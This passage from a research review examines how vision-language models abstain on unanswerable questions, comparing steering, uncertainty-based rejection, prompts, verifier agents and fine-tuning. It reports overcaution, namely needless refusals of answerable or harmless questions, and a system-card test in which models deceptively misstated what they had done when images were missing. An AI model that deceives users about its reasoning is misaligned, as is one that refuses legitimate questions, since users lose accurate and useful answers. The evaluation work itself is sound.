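Steering alone improved on the unsteered model for all three types, but simple rejection did better on two of them. On AAD, log-probability rejection scored 11 points higher than Dr. No. Hasanov and colleagues write that Dr. No improves on the abstention prompt for all three types, but in their own results it does not for AAD or IASD.

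Dr. No combined with the prompt had the best average, 49.2%, only about one point above log-probability rejection. The 95% intervals largely overlap, at 46.5% to 51.5% for the combination and 45.8% to 50.4% for rejection. The combination's clearest success was on IASD, at 55.5%.

The uncertainty scores that take the least compute also did best. Semantic entropy needs five sampled answers and was worse than log-probability on every type. This is unsurprising because the answers are single letters, and semantic entropy has no different wordings to group. Maximum softmax probability gave the same results as log-probability, since both scores rank the inputs identically when the answer is one token.

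Rejection can only turn answers into abstentions, so in the IVQD comparison it can't have raised accuracy on ordinary questions or lowered abstention on the IVQD questions. Yet accuracy was 78.3% with log-probability rejection and 76.3% for the unsteered model, and abstention was 76.3% against 78.1%. The two runs must have differed in some other way, and rejection probably changed very few answers. The apparent gain from 53.4% to 54.7% is therefore not evidence about uncertainty scores, but it gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. Dr. No's gain of 4.2 points is larger, though it amounts to only about 15 of the 356 questions.

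Dual accuracy also does not show that the methods differ greatly in how often they refuse ordinary questions. On the AAD set, log-probability rejection raised abstention on unsolvable questions from 32.3% to 78.7% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ones from 81.1% to 61.6%. Dr. No raised abstention only to 40.9% but kept ordinary accuracy at 80.4%. Hasanov and colleagues chose the thresholds to maximise average dual accuracy, and a less strict threshold would reject fewer questions.

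### Why a missing option is different

Hasanov and colleagues also used the mined features as a detector, without steering the model. The features separated answerable from unanswerable questions best on IASD and IVQD and worst on AAD. The researchers conclude that the features respond to incompatibility between parts of the input, and that detecting that an answer is missing is a different task.

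In the earlier example of the dog on a beach, irrelevant options or a picture of a bridge would not fit the question. If only "sand" is missing, the remaining options, such as "grass" and "snow", still fit the question, so the model has to check each one against the picture.

Uncertainty scores suit questions whose correct option has been removed, because several poor options often remain. A model that gave "sand" a probability of 0.95 might split its probability between "grass" and "snow" once "sand" is gone. Log-probability reflects this split even if no internal feature represents a missing answer.

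The explanation is plausible, but the way Hasanov and colleagues selected their examples may also have contributed. A quarter of the unanswerable GQA questions lacked the right option, but the filter removed every question on which LLaVA failed to abstain. If LLaVA rarely abstained when an option was missing, as its MM-UPD results suggest, few of these questions would have remained to influence the choice of features. Finding features separately for each kind of question would show whether the weakness on AAD comes from the task or from the filter.

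### The gain on UNK-VQA

Hasanov and colleagues score results on UNK-VQA, the dataset of altered questions and images, by the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. This score rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. The table adds one calculated row for a system that randomly replaces 16% of LLaVA's replies with "Unanswerable".

| Method | Answerable | Unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
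|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Random replacement (calculated) | 31.5 | 43.9 | 36.7 |
| Rejection by log-probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 |
| Rejection by self-judgement | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 29.4 | 53.8 | 38.0 |
| Steering without an SAE | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |

Random replacement did as well as log-probability rejection, so the log-probability score carried almost no useful information here. With the same accuracy on answerable questions, Dr. No abstained on 50.3% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 43.9% for random replacement.

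Two much simpler interventions came close to Dr. No. One adds a fixed bonus to the logit of the "Unanswerable" option for every input. It reached 38.0% with a bonus of 2 and 36.3% with a bonus of 1, the value used in the main comparison. The other applies the steering formula directly to the hidden states, without an SAE, and reached 38.2%. The SAE seems more useful on MM-UPD, where Dr. No averaged 44.4% and steering without an SAE averaged 40.3%.

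The choice of features matters. Steering randomly selected SAE features gave 35.6% on UNK-VQA and 38.1% on MM-UPD, practically the same as without steering.

Hasanov and colleagues also changed the wording of the "Unanswerable" option and report that Dr. No's gain stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 points. In one row, the published harmonic means don't match the accuracies. With the option "The image does not provide enough information", the unsteered model scored 32.9% on answerable questions and 46.1% on unanswerable ones. The harmonic mean of these figures is 38.4%, but the published value is 34.8%. For Dr. No, the accuracies of 25.6% and 63.0% give 36.4%, not the published 38.4%. If the accuracies are right, steering made the result worse with this wording, and rewording the option helped almost as much as Dr. No did.

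The abstention prompt, which helped on MM-UPD, made LLaVA refuse nearly every question on UNK-VQA. Combining the prompt with Dr. No lowered the harmonic mean further, to 7.6%.

### Results for Qwen3.5-2B

An appendix repeats the tests on Qwen3.5-2B, a newer but smaller model. The first three columns show dual accuracy and the last shows the harmonic mean.

| Method | AAD | IASD | IVQD | UNK-VQA |
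|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.7 | 41.4 | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Rejection by entropy | 54.2 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Rejection by self-judgement | 54.9 | 49.5 | 55.1 | 38.3 |
| Dr. No | 52.2 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 39.6 |
| Dr. No with abstention prompt | 52.5 | 60.0 | 54.4 | 38.1 |

Steering improves Qwen much more than LLaVA, partly because unsteered Qwen abstained on only 12.6% of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions. Replacing Qwen's answers with abstentions at random would raise its harmonic mean to no more than about 34%, so Dr. No's 39.6% reflects some ability to identify unanswerable questions.

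Hasanov and colleagues again find that AAD is the hardest type for steering, but the evidence is weak. Dr. No abstained on slightly fewer AAD questions than IVQD questions (70.7% against 73.6%), but its dual accuracy was higher on AAD. It was two points behind entropy rejection on AAD and five points behind on IVQD, the type on which steering had done best with LLaVA. Where steering does well therefore depends on the model as well as the type of mismatch.

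In text-only tests, Dr. No raised Qwen's average harmonic mean on three sets of mathematics problems from 71.1% to 77.6%, compared with 76.1% for the best rejection method. Dr. No didn't help with questions that require combining facts from several passages.

### Labelled questions for tuning

Dr. No doesn't need the model's training data, but it needs two sets of labelled examples. One is the 25,000 GQA questions, and the other is for choosing the layer, the strength and the other settings. For UNK-VQA, the second set was the benchmark's own validation questions. For MM-UPD, Hasanov and colleagues used the questions that Vardi and colleagues had released with CLIP-UP, which cover the same three types of mismatch. They set the rejection thresholds on the same data, so the comparison is fair, but both approaches were tuned on the kinds of bad input they were tested on, which isn't possible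 for a user who doesn't know what kinds to expect.

The benefit of steering depends heavily on the layer and strength chosen. Layer 24 with a strength of 5 worked best for UNK-VQA, and layer 16 with a strength of 2 worked best for MM-UPD. Raising the strength to 5 at layer 16 lowered average dual accuracy on MM-UPD to 38.9%, which removed nearly all the benefit.

### Steering in newer models

Newer models also respond to steering. *TRAPSBench* (2026) steers Qwen3-VL-8B along a direction for unanswerable video questions. The direction came from hidden states under a plain question-answering prompt, but it still controlled the model's behaviour under the benchmark's own prompt.

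*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. The model should ask which man the user means or give an answer for each. The study tested Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B on two datasets, one for each kind of response.

Steering alone had little effect. Qwen3-VL produced a clarification request in 3% of ambiguous cases with steering, 44% with a suitable prompt and 92% with both. Across models and datasets, the combination produced the special response for 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also for 66.3% of clear ones. Over both kinds of question, 59.0% of responses were appropriate with the combination, slightly less than the 61.6% average for the prompt alone.

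Riedler and colleagues addressed this by training a linear classifier on hidden states to predict whether a question is ambiguous. The system adds the steering vector if the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise. The share of clear questions that got a needless response fell to 17.0%, and the models handled 77.0% of all questions appropriately.

Most of this improvement comes from detecting ambiguity, not from steering. The main comparison leaves out a simpler system that uses the classifier to switch the prompt on and off. Such a system would also work with a closed model if an open one supplied the hidden states; the same Qwen3-VL classifier already controlled the steering of all three models. On the clarification dataset, where the classifier was only 77.2% accurate, its mistakes accounted for 72% to 96% of the remaining errors in behaviour, depending on the model.

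A model can also respond in the right way but get the facts wrong. When people checked each model's replies to 50 ambiguous questions, 26 to 31 replies covered several possible people or objects and described them correctly. Another 9 to 16 covered several but contained factual errors.

### One signal or several

Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention and that different causes of abstention have their own signals. Their results clearly support the first conclusion in practical terms, since neither steering nor any uncertainty score was best on every type of mismatch. The results don't establish that separate signals exist, because the study used one pooled set of features and never compared features from different causes.

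In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) made that comparison for text-only models. They computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about invented entities and harmful requests. To avoid picking up unrelated differences, they used pairs of questions that differ only in the relevant phrase, such as "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" and "the film *Casino Royale*".

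In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarities between the most effective directions were 0.16 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 for missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, while two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have one with a magnitude of about 0.02, so the overlap is small but probably not accidental. The three causes seem to have mostly separate signals with a small shared part.

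That study used no images, and its categories don't match those of MM-UPD, so the result may not carry over to mismatched pictures and options. Some vision-language models may also have only weak signals of whether a question is answerable. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) combined seven signals from InstructBLIP, an older model, and separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 53%.

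The shared part can cause side effects. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, Qwen3-4B stopped responding that it didn't recognise a fictional film character and invented an actress who had played her. They warn that steering a model to refuse less often could also weaken its refusal of harmful requests.

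## How leading models respond when the evidence is missing or contradictory

Because outsiders can't steer a closed model, they can only change the prompt, add a second model to check the answer, or rely on the developer's training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested the first two options on OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. These models were strong in 2025, but newer ones have surpassed them, so the scores may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

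### How MM-AQA makes questions unanswerable

The MM-AQA benchmark by Madhusudhan and colleagues has 2,079 samples, of which 1,137 are answerable and 942 are not. It combines 553 questions from ten subjects in the university-level test MMMU, mostly in science and engineering, with 1,526 questions about long documents with tables and charts. The researchers made the unanswerable samples by changing answerable ones in 22 ways, 13 for the MMMU questions and nine for the document questions.

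How a question is altered depends on where the necessary information is. For science questions, a language model first rates how much each question relies on its picture. If the picture is essential, a program damages it, for example by covering at least 70% of it with black rectangles. If the text carries most of the information, a language model rewrites the question. In one engineering question, the task is to find the load at which a column would punch through a concrete foundation. The rewritten version allows two calculation methods that give different results, with no indication of which to use.

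Two vision-language models then judged each altered sample, which stayed in the benchmark if both called it unanswerable. If both could answer it and justify the answer, the program tried again, up to five times. People decided the cases where the two models disagreed. Madhusudhan and colleagues report that three annotators reviewed samples from each part of the benchmark and confirmed 98% of the unanswerable labels. The judging models came from the same families as the tested ones, which probably makes the benchmark easier, because the procedure removes unanswerable samples that both judges mistook for answerable.

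The changes can also leave obvious traces. The program adds black rectangles only to unanswerable samples. One published rewrite, about a sliding ladder, is more than twice as long as the original, although the rules limit rewrites to 120% of that length. A detector trained on MM-AQA could learn these clues, which are similar to the blank table cells in TUBench, but the models in this study had no such training.

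### How the benchmark scores abstention

A program searches each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and counts a match as an abstention. The two main measures are the share of answerable questions that the model answers correctly and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains.

A third measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), combines them. If C is the number of correct answers, T the number of correct abstentions, W the number of wrong answers to either kind of question, and F the number of needless abstentions, then

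MCC = (CT − WF) / √[(C + W)(C + F)(T + W)(T + F)].

A perfect system has an MCC of 1. Wrong answers to answerable questions also lower the score, so it measures knowledge as well as abstention. A system that abstained on exactly the right science questions but answered only 79% of the others correctly would score about 0.80. A model with Sonnet's accuracy that abstained at random on half the science questions would score about −0.23, although Madhusudhan and colleagues list random abstention as zero. A slightly negative MCC is therefore not necessarily worse than chance.

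### The effect of a strong instruction

The standard prompt asks for an answer and doesn't mention abstaining. The strong version adds a warning that any mistake could have extreme consequences and that the user would be fined and imprisoned for it. It tells the model to say "I Don't Know" if it is unsure.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published rates, are the percentages for answerable questions.

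| Model | Science, standard | Science, strong | Documents, standard | Documents, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 (0) | 41.7 (5) | 17.0 (2) | 71.2 (9) |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 (1) | 37.2 (11) | 2.0 (1) | 53.5 (7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0 (1) | 18.2 (2) | 3.6 (1) | 37.9 (7) |

With the standard prompt, the models answered nearly everything. The strong instruction raised Sonnet's abstention rate on unanswerable science questions from about 1% to about 42%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only one point. A general reluctance to answer would have affected both kinds equally. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have signs of uncertainty that don't normally affect their answers, which agrees with the VAD-R results on judging and answering.

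The threats were probably unnecessary. Another prompt asked Sonnet to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. With this prompt, Sonnet abstained on 62.8% of the unanswerable science questions and correctly answered 64.3% of the others, better on both than with the threats. On the document questions, it abstained on 82.8% of the unanswerable ones but correctly answered only 46.4% of the answerable ones, compared with 64.6% under the strong instruction. The best prompt depends on the test, as it did with MM-UPD.

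Asking for step-by-step reasoning, without asking about missing evidence, had almost no effect. Sonnet abstained on 1.6% of the unanswerable science questions and GPT-5 on 0.6% of the unanswerable document questions.

Stated confidence was more useful. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 then abstained on 39.0% of the unanswerable science questions and 58.6% of the unanswerable document questions, slightly more than with the strong instruction alone. But they chose this cut-off using the test questions. When they tuned it separately for Sonnet, the best value was 1 for science and 4 for documents.

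### Removed evidence and contradictory evidence

The next table breaks down the results for Sonnet with the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | Change | Example | Samples | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Missing visual information | Black rectangles cover most of the picture | 80 | 26.2 |
| Science | Obscured picture | Heavy blur or extreme darkness | 60 | 43.3 |
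| Science | Rewritten question | The question refers to something not in the picture | 65 | 78.5 |
| Science | Ambiguity | Two interpretations lead to different answers | 48 | 45.8 |
| Documents | Removed evidence | Half the relevant pages are hidden and the rest cropped | 354 | 86.4 |
| Documents | Corrupted evidence | Numbers in a table are wrong or erased | 196 | 71.4 |
| Documents | Contradiction | An added note conflicts with the question's content | 85 | 37.6 |
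| Documents | Outside the document's scope | The question asks about a year the document doesn't cover | 54 | 64.8 |

On the documents, Sonnet abstained far more often when evidence was removed than when a note contradicted it. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when the input's structure makes the problem obvious, as when a page is missing, but try to recover an answer when the evidence is damaged or inconsistent.

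The science results complicate this explanation. Missing visual information was the hardest change for the models, although a person would easily notice black rectangles over most of a picture. Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that the question still reads normally and parts of the picture remain visible. This may be why, but they didn't measure how obvious each change was separately from how often the model abstained. The science questions also come with answer options, which may encourage guessing. Because MMMU has been public since 2023, the models may also have seen some of its questions and answers in training.

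The contradiction samples have a more serious problem, because the document still contains the original, correct evidence. Suppose a company report gives annual sales as 40 million dollars, and an unsigned note at the end says 45 million. A careful reader could answer "40 million, although a note at the end says 45 million". This is more helpful than "I don't know", but MM-AQA counts it as a failure to abstain. The 37.6% therefore doesn't measure how often Sonnet overlooked the conflict. Checking whether its replies mentioned the conflict would help to measure that.

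### Adding a second model to check the answer

Madhusudhan and colleagues also built two multi-agent systems, in which separate calls to a model play different roles. A "reasoner" proposes an answer, and a "verifier" receives the question, the evidence and the proposed answer. A controller passes messages between them but does no reasoning.

In the sequential design, the verifier either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". In the iterative design, it can instead send the answer back for revision, for up to three rounds. If it still rejects the answer in the last round, the system abstains.

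The table gives percentages for the science questions with the standard prompt. The two middle columns are calculated from the published rates.

| System | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 60.7 | 39 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Sonnet, sequential | 38.2 | 12 | 50 | 82.9 |
| Sonnet, iterative | 39.3 | 12 | 49 | 77.8 |
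| GPT-5 alone | 68.3 | 30 | 1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, sequential | 53.6 | 25 | 22 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5, iterative | 59.1 | 29 | 12 | 45.8 |

Sequential checking made Sonnet abstain on most unanswerable questions, but also on half of the answerable ones. Its correct answers fell by 22.5 percentage points, more than a third of those it gave without the verifier. The verifier also reduced wrong answers to answerable questions from 39% to 12%. The benchmark's two main measures don't capture this reduction in errors, though it could matter more than the lost answers in a medical or legal setting.

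The verifier's instructions explain some of the needless abstention. They rank approving a wrong answer as worse than abstaining, and in the sequential design they require abstention whenever the answer is wrong, even if the question is answerable. Madhusudhan and colleagues did not report results for a more lenient verifier, so the needless abstention may result more from this prompt than from checking in general.

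Extra rounds let GPT-5 recover some correct answers but made it abstain less on unanswerable questions. They made little difference for Sonnet. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that poor calibration, rather than too little reasoning, limits the systems. They recommend training models to abstain but did not test this in their experiments.

A single model with a good prompt often did as well as a multi-agent system. The prompt about missing evidence gave Sonnet an MCC of 0.334 on the science questions, compared with 0.287 for the best multi-agent result. On the documents, Sonnet alone scored 0.430 with the strong instruction, compared with 0.383 with a verifier. On both sets, Qwen's MCC was lower with a verifier than without one.

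Madhusudhan and colleagues emphasize that no system exceeded 65% on both answerable and unanswerable questions. This limit reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as poor abstention, since the models answered at most 68.3% of the answerable questions correctly even when they hardly ever abstained. On the documents, Sonnet missed the 65% mark by less than half a point, scoring 64.6% and 71.2% on the two types of question.

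### Whether a refusal comes with the right reason

MM-AQA counts an abstention as correct whatever explanation the model gives. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) also examines the explanations, using 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. Some questions need context from outside the image, while others have a false premise, are subjective or philosophical, or describe an object too vaguely.

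Suresh and colleagues kept each image and question the same and varied an added instruction. They tested small open models, so the study is better evidence about what causes refusals than about how often leading systems refuse. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.7 |
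| Refuse if the image lacks evidence, placed before the question | 40.9 | 65.4 | 65.0 |
| The same, placed after the question | 33.3 | 57.3 | 79.9 |
| Refuse harmful requests, placed before the question | 27.1 | 32.9 | 33.1 |
| Refuse requests that should not be answered, placed before the question | 55.3 | 57.4 | 56.2 |

Moving the evidence instruction after the question lowered refusal in the InternVL models and raised it in Qwen. More individual replies changed than these totals show. Depending on the model and instruction, the move switched 13.7% to 23.6% of replies from an answer to a refusal or the reverse. The smallest model also refused about twice as often when told to refuse harmful requests, although the questions were harmless.

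Another model, Qwen3.5, classified each refusal as citing insufficient evidence, citing safety or giving no clear reason. With the evidence instruction before the question, 77% to 86% of refusals cited insufficient evidence or a related problem, such as a false premise. This is the expected kind of reason, but Qwen3.5 did not check whether it was correct, so a refusal with a false reason, like the denial of the billboard in the VAD-R study, would still count as evidence-based.

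### Training that produces more refusals

Suresh and colleagues also trained the models on 10,000 examples with four methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce target replies. In the other three, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Without any added instruction, supervised fine-tuning raised refusal rates to between 87.7% and 94.9%, and ORPO did nearly as well. SimPO had little effect. DPO's effect varied widely by model, raising Qwen's refusal rate from 34.7% to 88.7% but InternVL3-8B's only from 26.6% to 31.1%.

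After supervised fine-tuning, 28% of InternVL3-2B's replies contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. A program that searches only for phrases such as "I can't tell" could miss the unsupported answer that follows.

The trained models refused none of the 176 requests to explain what was in an image, and their accuracy on MMMU didn't change detectably. Both results are reassuring, but the first test is very easy, because a model that had learned to reject nearly every specific question about a photo could still describe it when asked. The paired questions that Zhao and colleagues suggested would be a better test.

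Refusing more often may also be undesirable for some of these questions. About a third are subjective or philosophical, and the untrained models refused only 1% to 6% of those. A user who asks how a picture relates to loneliness may want an interpretation, even though the answer can't be determined from the picture alone.

The team also steered each model along a direction from the questions it answered to those it refused. Refusal rose by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points across the models and instructions, while random directions had no clear positive effect. But all the questions used to find the direction were unanswerable, so it captures the model's tendency to refuse and can't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

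### A model that rejects nearly every question

A high abstention rate can be uninformative. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 questions about 300 images of impossible scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological figures. One question asks what a mechanical horse in the image consumes to keep its machinery running. The paper tested LLaVA-7B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which are now old.

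Each question was asked once with four unsuitable answer options and once without options. In both cases, the prompt instructed the model to return the number 5 if its answer was uncertain. The table shows the range of abstention rates, in per cent, across the three kinds of image.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0–4 | 95–98 |
| GPT-4o | 48–74 | 69–93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14–34 | 50–81 |
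| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29 | 47–70 |

All four models abstained more when there were no options to choose from. LLaVA went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on 96.7% of the questions. But Saadat and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 ordinary questions from VQA v2.0, an older dataset, and LLaVA marked 97.2% of those as unanswerable. Gemini abstained on about 60% of the unanswerable questions and 15% of the ordinary ones, so its abstentions were a far better sign that a question was unanswerable.

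The prompt probably caused LLaVA's behaviour. Even the version without options includes the instruction "just write the option number", and 5 is the only number given. LLaVA may have written 5 to follow the required format, without judging the question. The stronger models were evidently less affected, since Gemini answered most of the ordinary questions.

The labels are also debatable. Saadat and colleagues treat "How does Zeus generate electricity?" as unanswerable, but a user may want the mythological explanation. In other cases, a model described the premise as nonsensical but still picked an option, which counts as a failure to abstain.

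### Questions whose image is missing

The most extreme case of missing evidence is a question about an image that the user never attached. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI counted a reply as deceptive if it misrepresented what the model had done or reasoned. By this measure, 9% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning model were deceptive, compared with 87% from its predecessor, o3.

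OpenAI had trained the new model for this situation by removing important content from requests, such as the image a question referred to, and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. The result therefore shows that such training can work on tests that closely resemble it.

The benefit seems to have been smaller elsewhere. On AbstentionBench, which contains underspecified and unanswerable questions, OpenAI reports that the model recognised 53% of the cases where it should abstain, up from 44% for o3. In MM-AQA, GPT-5 abstained on only 4.9% of the unanswerable science questions under the standard prompt. The tests aren't directly comparable, because MM-AQA counts any answer as a failure and OpenAI counts only deceptive replies. Still, learning to report a missing image apparently did not teach the model to abstain when most of an image was covered.

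A service doesn't need the model to detect a missing image, because an ordinary program can check whether the request includes a file. Such a program can't determine whether an attached photo shows the relevant detail.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes another kind of check, based on ordinary use. OpenAI took anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the replies for several kinds of deceptive behaviour. This gives a better idea of how often deception occurs in practice. But if few users forget to attach an image, the overall rate could stay low even if the model invented an answer every time an image was missing.

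OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. OpenAI lists this as a weakness when information may be missing and a strength when the user has supplied enough.
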